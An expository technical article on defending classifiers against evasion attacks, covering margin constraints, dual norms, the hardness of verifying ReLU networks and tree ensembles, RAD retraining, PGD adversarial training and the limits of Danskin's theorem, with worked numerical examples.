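# Large-Margin Training Against Evasion Attacks: How It Works and How Well It Protects

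## The requirement: one label throughout a ball around each training point

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs by the animal they show. Machine learning produces a classifier by adjusting numbers called weights until the program correctly labels a collection of examples, the training set. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained classifier's weights alone and changes an input, often very slightly, so that the classifier mislabels it. Large-margin training is a defence in which the defender picks a maximum size of change, ε, and tries to fit a classifier that gives each training example the same label under every change up to that size.

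Spammers evade filters by hand when they disguise tell-tale words or add words typical of honest mail. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) made this systematic by treating evasion as an optimisation problem. The attacker searches all inputs within a maximum distance of a malicious one for the input that the classifier scores as most legitimate. The main test was on detectors that used keyword counts to identify malicious PDF files. The simulated attacker could only add keywords, since removing them tends to corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear detector. A survey, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), credits this procedure with the first demonstration of evasion by optimisation, before the same weakness was discovered in deep neural networks.

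That discovery, by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, also dates from 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) recounts that on some image collections people could not tell the altered pictures from the originals by eye, and that one altered picture often fooled several networks with different designs or different training data. An adversarial example is an input that an attack finds within the permitted range of changes and that the current model mislabels. The usual illustration, repeated in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), pairs a photograph that a network correctly labels a panda with a seemingly identical one that it labels something else.

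### Distances, balls and the constraint

A norm makes "slightly" precise by assigning a length to the change from one input to another. Most of the literature uses one of three norms. The Euclidean norm is straight-line distance, the maximum norm is the largest absolute change to any single feature, and the Manhattan norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all features. The Manhattan norm was the natural choice for the PDF detector because it equals the number of keywords the attacker has added.

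We can interpret a value of ε only if we know the norm. A grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.1, the change has size 0.1 in the maximum norm, 2.8 in the Euclidean norm and 78.4 in the Manhattan norm.

The ε-ball around a point contains all the inputs within distance ε of it. In two dimensions, the ball is a disc under the Euclidean norm, a square under the maximum norm and a diamond under the Manhattan norm. ε is called the perturbation budget, and it is the largest change the defender plans for. Goodfellow and colleagues offer one way to judge its size, based on image precision. They argue that because an 8-bit image file discards detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, a classifier should not react to smaller differences if the classes are well separated. Their experiments on handwritten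 digits used a much larger ε of 0.25, on the grounds that each pixel in those images is essentially either ink or no ink.

Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, states the defender's requirement in one line. Let h be the classifier and (x, y) any training item, meaning an input x with its correct label y. Then

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ < ε, h(x′) = y.

This is the margin constraint. The margin of a correctly classified point is its distance to the nearest input that gets another label, so the constraint demands a margin of at least ε at every training point. (Zhu's strict inequality leaves out the surface of the ball, which matters only for inputs at distance exactly ε.)

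The requirement is hard to check because it must hold for every x′ in the ball. A ball in continuous space contains uncountably many points, and each one imposes a condition on h. Counting only the points that correspond to real image files still leaves too many for any computer to check one at a time. If each of 784 pixels can change by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction, each pixel can take 17 values, and the number of permitted images around a single training example has 965 digits.

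The conditions can also contradict each other. Let d be the smallest distance between two training points with different labels. If ε exceeds d/2, the balls around those two points overlap, and the constraint requires both labels in the overlap. No classifier can therefore have a margin larger than d/2. A sufficiently flexible classifier can reach this limit. For example, the rule "copy the label of the nearest training point" satisfies the constraint for every ε up to d/2. A less flexible type of classifier may not reach it. Suppose three points lie on a line, one unit apart, labelled plus, minus, plus. The balls stay disjoint up to ε = 0.5, but no single threshold classifies even the three points correctly. The largest achievable margin, γ, therefore depends on the type of classifier as well as on the training set and the norm.

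### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the infinitely many conditions reduce to a single inequality per training point. The classifier multiplies each feature in x by its weight in w, adds the products and a constant b, and outputs the sign of the total. If the labels are y = +1 and y = −1, the quantity y(w·x + b), called the score here, is positive exactly when the label is right.

Now let the attacker add a change δ of length at most ε. The score moves by y(w·δ), an amount that does not depend on x. Whatever the starting point, the attacker's best move is the same, and the largest fall available is ε times the dual norm of w. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, define the dual norm, written ‖w‖∗, as the largest absolute value that w·δ can take when δ has length at most 1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual,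 while the maximum and Manhattan norms are each other's. So

worst score in the ball = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖∗.

If that number is positive, every point in the ball has the right label. Dividing the score by ‖w‖∗ gives the margin.

For example, if w = (3, 4) and b = 0, the training point x = (1, 1) with label +1 has a score of 3 + 4 = 7.

| Norm for the attacker's change | ‖w‖∗ | Margin | Nearest point with score 0 |
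|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 5 | 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12) |
| Maximum | 7 | 1.0 | (0, 0) |
| Manhattan | 4 | 1.75 | (1, −0.75) |

With ε = 0.9 in the maximum norm, the attacker does best by lowering both features by 0.9, to (0.1, 0.1). The score there is 0.7, so the constraint holds. With ε = 1.1, the attacker can reach (−0.1, −0.1), where the score is −0.7, so the constraint fails. If ε = 1.1 is measured in the Euclidean norm instead, the same classifier's worst score is 1.5 and the constraint holds.

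The Manhattan row, where the attacker puts the whole change into the feature with the largest weight, describes the attack on the PDF detector. Biggio and colleagues observed that the attack on a linear classifier kept raising the count of the most heavily weighted keyword until it reached its limit, then moved on to the next keyword.

The dual norm also explains why linear classifiers on images are fragile. Against a maximum-norm attacker, it is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This sum grows with the number of features, so hundreds of invisible changes add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns scores into probabilities, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary test digits and 99% under attack at ε = 0.25.

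When a linear classifier can separate the training data, a support vector machine (SVM) chooses w and b to make the smallest margin as large as possible. Faghri and colleagues restate a result from robust optimisation that, for linear models and linearly separable data, three problems have the same solutions: finding the classifier that tolerates the largest ε, finding the one with the largest margin, and minimising ‖w‖∗ subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 at every training point. The third problem has one inequality per training point and no explicit attacker. With the Euclidean norm, it is the textbook SVM. This is why Zhu can call the margin constraint relatively easy to enforce for linear learners and impractical for others.

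Real data are often not separable, and the SVM then minimises the sum of the hinge losses, max(0, 1 − score), plus a penalty on the size of w. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this penalty defends against an adversary who may shift the training points by amounts whose lengths add up to at most c. Minimising the worst total hinge loss this adversary can cause is the same problem as minimising the ordinary total hinge loss plus c‖w‖∗. This holds because, when the data are not separable, every choice of w and b gets at least one point wrong. The loss at that point already rises as fast as its score falls, so shifting that point alone by c in the worst direction adds exactly c‖w‖∗, and no other way of dividing c among the points adds more.

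The theorem requires the hinge loss, non-separable data and a linear classifier. The classifier can also be linear after a fixed transformation of the inputs, but then the shifts happen in the transformed space. On separable data, the penalised total is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Most importantly for evasion, the theorem's adversary has one budget to share among all the training points, whereas the margin constraint lets an attacker move each point by ε. Xu and colleagues consider the second adversary too pessimistic for noise, but it seems the right one for a defender who expects somebody to tamper with every malicious file. An ordinary SVM penalty does not guarantee one label throughout an ε-ball around each point.

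When each point has its own ε, the term ε‖w‖∗ moves inside the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this for logistic regression under the maximum norm and contrasted it with weight decay, which adds a penalty on w outside the loss. They noted that the term inside the loss shrinks in effect as the classifier labels the examples correctly with high confidence, while weight decay still applies. On a neural network for handwritten digits, they got good results from training against attacks with ε = 0.25, but a weight-decay coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left the network stuck above 5% error on the training set.

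### Why the shortcut fails for networks and trees

The linear shortcut worked because a linear score has the same slope everywhere, but the slope of a neural network's score varies from point to point. The most common building block, the ReLU, passes a number on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A toy score with a single feature, s(x) = 1 − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), shows the problem. Its slope at x = 0 is zero, so a calculation from the local slope predicts that no small change will flip the label, but at x = 0.9 the score is −0.6 and the label has flipped.

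With many ReLUs, each combination of "on" and "off" gives a region where the score is linear and the old formula would apply, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an algorithm that delays deciding whether each unit is on or off for as long as possible, and used it to prove some robustness properties, for certain inputs, of networks designed for use on aircraft. A follow-up, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), reports that there were 45 of these networks with 300 ReLUs each, while earlier methods had handled networks about a tenth of that size. Checking every combination for one such network would mean up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits.

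Probably no method can avoid the explosion for every network. *Reluplex* also proves that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows why with a construction based on a logical puzzle. The puzzle is to choose true or false for every variable so that m clauses, each of the form "A or B or not C", all hold. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each clause becomes four ReLUs that together add exactly 1/3 to the score if at least one of the clause's three parts is true, and 0 if none is. An input with values strictly between 0 and 1 never scores higher than the true-or-false assignment it rounds to. The highest score over the box of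 inputs is therefore m/3 if the puzzle has a solution, and lower if it has none. That box is a maximum-norm ball of radius 0.5 around its centre, so anyone who could always find the highest-scoring point in such a ball quickly could solve all these puzzles quickly.

Tree ensembles, which are popular for tabular data and malware, have the same difficulty. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether feature 3 is above 0.5, and returns a number at the end. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. For a single tree, we can easily find the worst case by listing its endpoints, discarding those whose region misses the ball, and taking the worst of the rest. Adding trees makes this hard, because the worst endpoint of one tree may need feature 3 to be high while the worst endpoint of another needs it to be low. We can encode the same puzzle in an ensemble by building one tree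 per clause, which tests the clause's three variables against 0.5 and returns 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. The ensemble's highest score over the box is then the largest number of clauses that can hold at once.

Nonlinearity makes verification hard. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, notes that the standard verification problems have efficient algorithms when every unit outputs its total unchanged, which makes the whole network linear. With ReLUs, confirming that the output stays within stated limits for all permitted inputs is co-NP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete. A violation can be confirmed quickly once someone finds it, but there may be no short proof that none exists.

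These statements are about the worst network anyone could build. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify, but does show that, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, adding small random noise to all the weights would not remove the worst cases. In practice, a defender can use an attack or a proof method instead of finding the exact worst point. An attack searches the ball but may miss the worst point, and so understate the danger. A proof method puts an upper limit on how bad any point in the ball could be, and this limit may overstate the danger.

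### Penalties and measurements

Most training methods do not impose the margin constraint as a constraint. They use the robust loss, which is the largest loss the model suffers anywhere in the ε-ball around a training point, and, as Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, set out, they choose the weights θ to minimise its average over the m training points:

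minimise over θ: (1/m) · Σᵢ max { loss(θ; x′, yᵢ) : ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε }.

Adversarial training approximates the inner maximum, the hard problem discussed in the last few paragraphs, with an attack on the current model. Even if the inner maximum were solved exactly, this objective would still differ from the constraint. The constraint has to hold at every point, but the objective is an average, so a good result at one point can offset a bad one at another.

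Faghri and colleagues make the argument in general terms, and a numerical example illustrates it. With 100 training points and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), suppose model A has a worst score of 0.1 in every ball. It narrowly satisfies the constraint everywhere, and its average robust loss is 0.64. Model B has a worst score of 5 in 99 of the balls and −1 in the last, so it violates the constraint, but its average robust loss is only 0.02. Minimizing the average loss therefore favors B, as long as something such as a weight penalty prevents all of A's scores from being multiplied by fifty. Whether this is a problem depends on the application. It is one if an attacker can choose which input to tamper with, because the attacker can pick the point where B fails.

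Methods for measuring the finished classifier are also split between searching and proving. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that it labels correctly. Bertolace and colleagues divide the errors that an ideal attacker could cause into inputs the classifier gets wrong anyway and inputs it gets right but which lie within ε of the decision boundary. Nobody can count the second group exactly for a large network.

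Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper estimate of the true share, meaning the share labeled correctly throughout the ε-ball, because the attack may miss adversarial examples. Certified accuracy is the share for which a proof guarantees the correct label throughout the ε-ball, though a proof based on random sampling gives this guarantee only with a stated confidence. It is a lower estimate, because a proof method may fail on a ball that is safe. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test inputs correctly, and 35 of those 90 lie within ε of the decision boundary. The true share is then 55%. If an attack finds adversarial examples for 25 of the 35, the robust accuracy is 65%, and if a proof method succeeds on 40 of the 55 safe inputs, the certified accuracy is 40%.

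For a linear classifier, the two measures can be equal because a formula gives the worst point. The 99% error rate on 3s and 7s was therefore exact. Goodfellow and colleagues also report that a neural network mislabelled 89.4% of the digits under the same one-step attack at the same budget. For a neural network, the step only approximates the worst point, so a better search could have produced a higher error rate.

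The 2013 PDF experiments show that an attack-based figure can greatly overstate robustness. Neural networks at first looked much more robust than SVMs. Biggio and colleagues traced this to regions where the network's score was nearly flat, which made their search stop after a few steps without finding an evasion. When they added a term that pulled the search towards known legitimate files, many more of the malicious files evaded the same networks.

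## Adding the attacker's examples and refitting

The margin constraint puts infinitely many conditions on a classifier, but an attack can pick out a few that the current classifier breaks. Defenders therefore usually work in a loop:

1. Fit a classifier to the training set.
2. From each training point x, run an attack that searches the ε-ball around x for an input x′ that the classifier mislabels.
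3. Add every x′ that the attack finds to the training set, with the original label of x.
4. Refit the classifier and return to step 2, until the attack finds nothing new or the computing budget runs out.

Step 3 keeps the original label because a spam email with a few words changed is still spam. Zhu describes adversarial training as a heuristic of this kind and notes that the added inputs don't have to fool the current classifier. An input just on the correct side of the decision boundary still adds to the loss, so it pushes the boundary away at the next fit.

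Versions of the loop differ in their attack, their refit rule and how long they keep the added examples. These choices affect what anyone can prove about the finished classifier.

### Cutting-set methods

Engineers used loops like this before anyone studied adversarial examples in neural networks. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace robust optimisation, the search for the decision with the best worst case over a set of possible data, to a 1973 proposal by Soyster. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, describe a general procedure for such problems, in which an engineer wants the cheapest design that satisfies certain constraints for every value of an uncertain quantity u in a known set. In each round, a solver finds the cheapest design that satisfies the constraints for a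 finite list of values of u. A "pessimizing oracle", a subroutine for worst-case analysis, then looks for the value of u at which this design violates each constraint most, and adds the values that cause violations to the list. The rounds end when the largest violation is below a chosen tolerance.

For a linear classifier, we choose w and b to minimize the size of w. The attacker's change δ is uncertain, so each training item i must satisfy yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δ) + b) ≥ 1 for every δ of length at most ε.

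One of Mutapcic and Boyd's examples is an array of 40 antennas that should reject signals from unwanted directions. Each antenna may sit slightly away from its planned position. A design made without accounting for these errors had a gain of only 0.0026 in the unwanted directions when every antenna was exactly in place, but it was extremely sensitive to position errors. The robust design had a gain of 0.205 with the antennas in place and 0.212 in the worst case. The procedure took 20 rounds to produce this design, and the design was already very good after 10.

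The solver uses only some of the constraints, so its minimum objective value is never higher than that of the best fully robust design. If an exact oracle then finds no violated constraint, the current design must be the best robust one.

The loop is also guaranteed to stop if the designs lie in a bounded region and a constraint's value changes by at most G for each unit of change in the design. When a design violates a constraint by more than the tolerance V, the oracle adds that constraint to the list, and every later design has to satisfy it. Each later design must therefore be more than V/G away from the one that violated the constraint, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many designs that far apart. Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues (2014) point out in *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* that the total running time can still be exponential in the number of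 dimensions, although they call the method's practical performance impressive.

Adversarial training differs from this procedure in two ways. First, it adds the new point as a training item rather than an enforced constraint. A solver must satisfy every constraint, but a learning algorithm may misclassify the new item if that lowers losses elsewhere. In Zhu's description, the defender only hopes that the next classifier will label the item correctly. The key step in the proof no longer holds, because a classifier that can repeat a mistake need not move away from its predecessor.

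The second is that the attack may miss the worst point. Mutapcic and Boyd allow for approximate oracles, but warn that these underestimate the violation and can end the loop too early. They suggest running the oracle at maximum effort for the final check. For the case where each uncertain number has its own range, they give a cheap approximate oracle that sets each number to one end of its range, according to the sign of the slope. Five years later, Goodfellow and colleagues used the same step as an attack on neural networks. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacked input is

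x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ; x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓ loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each feature. The attack moves every feature by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

### One round by hand

In a small example, the training points are (1, 0) with label plus and (−1, 0) with label minus, and the attacker has a Euclidean budget of ε = 0.8. The current classifier has w = (0.6, 0.8) and no offset. Since w has length 1, a point's score is its signed distance from the boundary. The two points score 0.6 and −0.6, so the classifier labels both correctly, but its margin of 0.6 is smaller than ε.

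The worst change to (1, 0) is a step of length 0.8 in the direction opposite w. This moves the point to (1, 0) − 0.8·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.52, −0.64), where the score is 0.312 − 0.512 = −0.2. The classifier mislabels this point, so it is an adversarial example. By symmetry, the attack moves (−1, 0) to (−0.52, 0.64). Adding both adversarial examples brings the training set to four points.

If we refit by choosing the separator with the largest margin on all four points, we get w = (0.8, −0.6). Its score is 0.8 at (1, 0) and also 0.416 + 0.384 = 0.8 at (0.52, −0.64). The margin at the original training points rises from 0.6 to 0.8, so the margin constraint holds after one round. An attack of length exactly 0.8 can reach the boundary but not cross it. The largest achievable margin on the original points is γ = 1, with w = (1, 0), but the loop stops once the attack fails.

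If the refit rule accepts any separator that labels the four points correctly, it might return w = (0.6, −0.8). This classifies (0.52, −0.64) correctly, with a score of 0.824. But (1, 0) is still only 0.6 from the boundary, so the defender has gained no margin, and the next attack produces the mirror image (0.52, 0.64), again with a score of −0.2. Once the second pair of examples is also in the training set, a separator without an offset is only guaranteed a margin above 0.776, so a third round may still be necessary. Even in the easiest case, a linear classifier with exact attacks, the refit rule determines whether the defender finishes in one round or makes no progress.

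### RAD: keep every example

In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) found a version of the loop that allows a proof, even though the added examples are only training items. They call it RAD, for "retraining with adversarial examples". Earlier work, such as adversarial boosting of tree ensembles, had also retrained on inputs found by attacks, but without a general analysis.

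RAD is meant for detectors, so the attacker changes only malicious items. The defender can choose any learning algorithm and any attack. The attack, O(θ, x), takes the current weights θ and a malicious item x and returns the version of x that the attacker would send. Each malicious training item xᵢ has a collection Nᵢ, which starts empty. In each round, the defender trains on the original data and all the collections, runs the attack on every xᵢ, and adds the result to Nᵢ if it is new. RAD never removes anything from the collections, and it stops when a full round adds nothing.

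The proof compares the adversarial risk A(θ), which the defender would like to minimise, with the retraining loss R(θ), which the learning algorithm minimises. A(θ) is the sum of the losses on the unmodified benign items, the losses on the malicious items after the attack on θ has changed them, and a penalty on the size of the weights. R(θ) has the same penalty and benign losses, but for each malicious item it adds the losses at xᵢ and at everything in Nᵢ.

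Let θ̂ be the weights when RAD stops. Because the last round added nothing, each attack result O(θ̂, xᵢ) was already in Nᵢ. So R(θ̂) contains every term of A(θ̂), plus the losses on the original malicious items and on older examples. Losses are never negative, which gives

R(θ̂) ≥ A(θ̂) ≥ the smallest possible adversarial risk.

Li and colleagues summarise this by saying that retraining minimises an upper bound on the optimal adversarial risk. That claim is weak on its own, because any classifier's adversarial risk is an upper bound on the smallest possible one. The first inequality is more useful. It shows that the trained classifier's risk against this particular attack, on the training data, is at most R(θ̂), which the defender can read off the training run.

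The bound can be loose. If a malicious item has collected ten adversarial examples and the final classifier has a loss of 0.1 on each of them and on the original, the item contributes 1.1 to R and only 0.1 to A. The learning algorithm also fits the classifier to old examples that an attacker facing the current classifier would not send.

Li and colleagues warn that fixing this imbalance by deleting old examples or giving them less weight destroys the guarantee. Suppose an item has five added examples and the defender gives each of the six versions a weight of one sixth. If the loss is 3 on the version the attacker would now send and 0 on the others, the item contributes 0.5 to the weighted total, while the true risk is 3. If the defender has deleted that version, the item contributes nothing.

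A defender could count each malicious item once and still keep the guarantee by using the largest loss among its versions instead of the sum. At termination, that largest loss is at least the loss on the current attack result. If the attack always finds the highest loss and the learning algorithm reaches the true minimum, this variant is a cutting-set method and the bound becomes exact. However, ordinary training software minimises sums, so the variant would lose one of RAD's attractions, its ability to wrap any existing learning algorithm without modification.

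The guarantee also holds only if the loop stops. If there are finitely many possible inputs, it must stop, because the collections cannot grow forever. With continuous features it might not stop, but Li and colleagues report that the runs that met the stopping condition took only 5 to 20 rounds.

The larger gap comes from the attack, because a real attacker may find a better evasion than O does. Li and colleagues' attack minimises the classifier's score plus a penalty that rises with distance from the original item, by changing one feature at a time and restarting from random points. For a linear classifier with continuous features, it finds the attacker's best response. For other models it may stop at a local optimum and miss the best response. A second theorem covers this case by adding an allowance for extra errors that depends on the probability of a miss. With 1,000 malicious training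 items, a 1% chance of a miss on each and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 19 errors. In their experiments the miss probability fell quickly as they added restarts. For a large network, though, nobody can compute the true optimum, so researchers can only estimate the miss probability by comparing the attack with a longer run of itself.

Li and colleagues tested how much the loose bound worsens RAD's results in practice by comparing it with SMA, an earlier method that minimises the adversarial risk itself, on a set of Enron emails. SMA writes the problem as a large linear programme in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and adds constraints only as they are needed, as a cutting-set method does. With 30 yes-or-no features per email, RAD's classifiers had nearly the same F₁ score (a combined measure of how much spam a filter catches and how rarely it flags honest mail) as SMA's,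 while an ordinary SVM was far more fragile. RAD was also much faster than SMA. The test is encouraging, but it covers one data set and very few features. SMA cannot handle more than about 30 features, so nobody can repeat the comparison at the scale where a defender would want RAD.

Li and colleagues compared retrained classifiers with ordinary ones at that larger scale, with 2,000 word frequencies per email or 784 pixels per handwritten digit. Retraining kept accuracy almost constant however easy they made it for the attacker to change an item, and it never significantly worsened performance on unmodified items. Most of these tests used the same kind of attack for training and evaluation, which favours the defence. In two tests, the defender assumed the wrong formula for how hard it is for the attacker to change an item, and they report that retraining still protected the classifier.

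The attack O does not have to be an optimiser. In an earlier experiment by Ke and colleagues, people rewrote ten spam and phishing emails to get them past an SVM filter, and the researchers fitted a model to their behaviour. Li and colleagues used this model as the attack in RAD, and the retrained filter was considerably more robust to the emails people had actually written. People were also much less effective than the automated attack, so training against an optimiser may prepare a filter for a stronger attacker than it will usually meet, though ten emails are too few to show how much stronger.

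### Neural networks: one gradient step per attack

RAD trains a new classifier in every round, on a training set that keeps growing. This is reasonable for an SVM but takes a great deal of computation for a large neural network. Continuing from the previous weights takes less. On a small test problem, Mutapcic and Boyd found that 20 rounds took 622 solver steps when each round started fresh and 124 when each began from the previous solution. Li and colleagues suggest that a learner trained by gradient descent need only take steps for the newly added items.

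Mądry and colleagues go further and take a single gradient step between attacks. They start from the average robust loss as the quantity to minimise, and each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with projected gradient descent (PGD), using the current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images, and take one step downhill.
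4. Discard the attacked images and draw the next batch.

PGD is the one-step attack broken into smaller steps, with a correction after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ; xₜ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size and Proj moves the result to the nearest point in the ε-ball around the original image. In the maximum norm, Proj clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. If a pixel was originally 0.50 and ε = 0.3, it may range from 0.20 to 0.80, so a step that takes it to 0.805 ends at 0.80. On MNIST (handwritten digits), Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), they used ε = 8 brightness levels out of 255 and 7 steps of 2 levels.

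The smaller steps let the attack respond to a slope that changes along the way, but they do not help if the slope is zero at the start, so PGD begins at a random point in the ball. The toy score s(x) = 1 − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) is flat around x = 0, so with ε = 0.9, an attack that starts at 0 never moves. A random start has a 0.4/1.8, or 22%, chance of landing above 0.5, where the score slopes downwards and PGD can move to the edge of the ball and flip the label. With five independent starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 72%, and with twenty it is 99%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a single failed attack is no evidence of robustness. During training, Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit from several starts per batch, since each image gets a new random start each time it is reused.

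A single gradient step is a very weak refit. For the earlier two training points and w = (0.6, 0.8), one step of size 0.1 on the logistic loss, averaged over the two adversarial examples, moves the weights to about (0.629, 0.765) and raises the margin from 0.600 to 0.635. The new classifier still mislabels the example it has just trained on, with a score of −0.16 instead of −0.20. After seven more rounds, each with a new attack, the margin is 0.81.

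Small steps suit a loop that discards its old examples. If the defender instead refitted completely in every round and accepted any separator, the loop could alternate forever between two classifiers, each with a margin of 0.6. For example, when w = (0.6, 0.8), the attack finds (0.52, −0.64), and the refit may return (0.6, −0.8). The attack then finds (0.52, 0.64). Because the earlier example is gone, (0.6, 0.8) separates the data again, and the refit may return it.

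For convex problems, some methods can safely discard old examples. Mutapcic and Boyd kept at most 250 constraints, choosing the most violated ones. Progress was slower and more erratic, but they still reached the best design. Ben-Tal and colleagues prove a guarantee for a method that keeps only one perturbation per constraint. Each round moves the perturbations a little in the harmful direction, then solves the ordinary problem with those perturbations fixed. The final answer is the average of the solutions from all rounds, and the number of rounds required does not depend directly on the dimension. The proof requires constraints that are convex in the design and concave in the perturbation, and neural networks satisfy neither condition.

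Discarding examples also changes how a defender should interpret the training loss. RAD's final training loss is at least as high as the risk under the chosen attack. In PGD training, the loss on the attacked images is at most the true robust loss, so it may be low because the network is robust or because the attack is weak.

Mądry and colleagues saw the second case when they trained with the one-step attack at a large ε. The network learned to handle only the narrow set of changes that this attack makes. One CIFAR-10 network classified 95.1% of test images correctly under the one-step attack but none under PGD. Training against PGD takes about k + 1 times as long as usual, because each of the k attack steps needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. That is 8 times as long for the CIFAR-10 settings and 41 times as long for MNIST.

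This method also requires a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class, even though they could learn to classify ordinary images. Larger networks correctly labelled every attacked training image, so PGD found no violations of the margin constraint in the training set.

### What Danskin's theorem justifies

To take a gradient step on the robust loss, the defender needs to know how that loss changes with the weights. The worst point in the ball moves whenever the weights change, but PGD training treats the attacked image as fixed and computes an ordinary gradient there.

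The usual justification is a theorem that Danskin published in 1967. Write φ(θ) for the largest loss over all permitted changes δ. Suppose that the set of permitted changes is closed and bounded, and that for each δ the loss has a gradient in θ that varies continuously. Then the rate at which φ changes as the weights move in a direction v is

the largest value of v · ∇θ loss(θ; x + δ*, y) over all worst-case changes δ*.

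If there is only one worst-case change, the gradient of φ is the gradient of the loss at that change, so the defender can ignore how that change shifts with the model's parameters.

If several changes are equally bad, the theorem guarantees less, and a step against the gradient at one of them may not reduce the robust loss. Mądry and colleagues had stated as a corollary that it always does, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. Mądry and colleagues proved that the robust loss rises when the weights move along the gradient, and inferred that it falls when they move the opposite way. This inference fails for a maximum of several functions, because a step that lowers the loss at one worst-case point may raise it at another.

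A linear classifier with one training item is enough to show the problem. The item is (1, 0) with label plus, and the attacker has a budget of 0.6 in the maximum norm. The lowest score the attacker can force is w₁ − 0.6·(|w₁| + |w₂|). A gradient step on the logistic loss adds a positive multiple of the attacked input to w, which is 0.1 in the table.

| Weights before | Input the attack returns | Weights after | Worst score before | Worst score after |
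|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | (0.4, −0.6), the only worst point | (1.04, 0.14) | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| (1, 0) | (0.4, −0.6), one of many worst points | (1.04, −0.06) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| (1, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6), not a worst point | (1.04, 0.26) | 0.28 | 0.26 |

In the first row, the theorem applies in its simple form and the step helps. In the second row, w₂ is zero, so changing the second feature does not affect the score. An exact attack may return (0.4, −0.6), and training on it gives the second feature a weight that the attacker can then exploit by changing that feature in the opposite direction. A smaller step still lowers the worst score, by an amount proportional to the step. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* notes that its own counterexample also holds for every learning rate.

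Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause a similar problem. If w₂ were 0.01 instead of zero, there would be a single worst point, and a small enough step would raise the worst score, but a step of 0.1 would overshoot and lower it.

The damage is temporary if the loss is convex in the weights, as it is for a linear classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the convex version of the theorem, in which the gradient at any worst-case point is a subgradient of φ. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the full result that the subgradients of φ are exactly the weighted averages of the gradients at all the worst-case points. A small enough step against a subgradient may raise the robust loss, but it moves the weights closer to every setting with a lower robust loss, so a sequence of shrinking steps still reaches a lower loss. This guarantee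 does not apply to neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights.

To remedy this, Latorre and colleagues use several adversarial examples per training item. They look for the combination of the examples' gradients that gives the steepest descent, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains. In the second row of the table, averaging (0.4, −0.6) and (0.4, 0.6) gives (0.4, 0). A step in that direction moves w to (1.04, 0) and raises the worst score to 0.416.

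The third row shows the effect of an inexact attack. The attack returns (0.4, 0.6), where the score is 0.52, and misses the true worst point. The training step raises the score at (0.4, 0.6) to 0.57, but the worst score in the ball falls. A defender who watched only the training loss would see progress. PGD on a network can make this mistake by stopping at a point that is only locally worst, though no competent attack would make it on a linear classifier. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply for this reason. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that the update can be misleading when the attack falls well short of the maximum, and that in practice people deliberately stop the attack early.

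Mądry and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They note that ReLU networks break the theorem's smoothness condition, but they expect this to be harmless because the points where it fails are so rare. Because PGD may find only a local maximum, they restrict the argument to a part of the ball where the point it found is the worst. Even leaving aside the problem of ties, the argument then covers only an attacker confined to that part.

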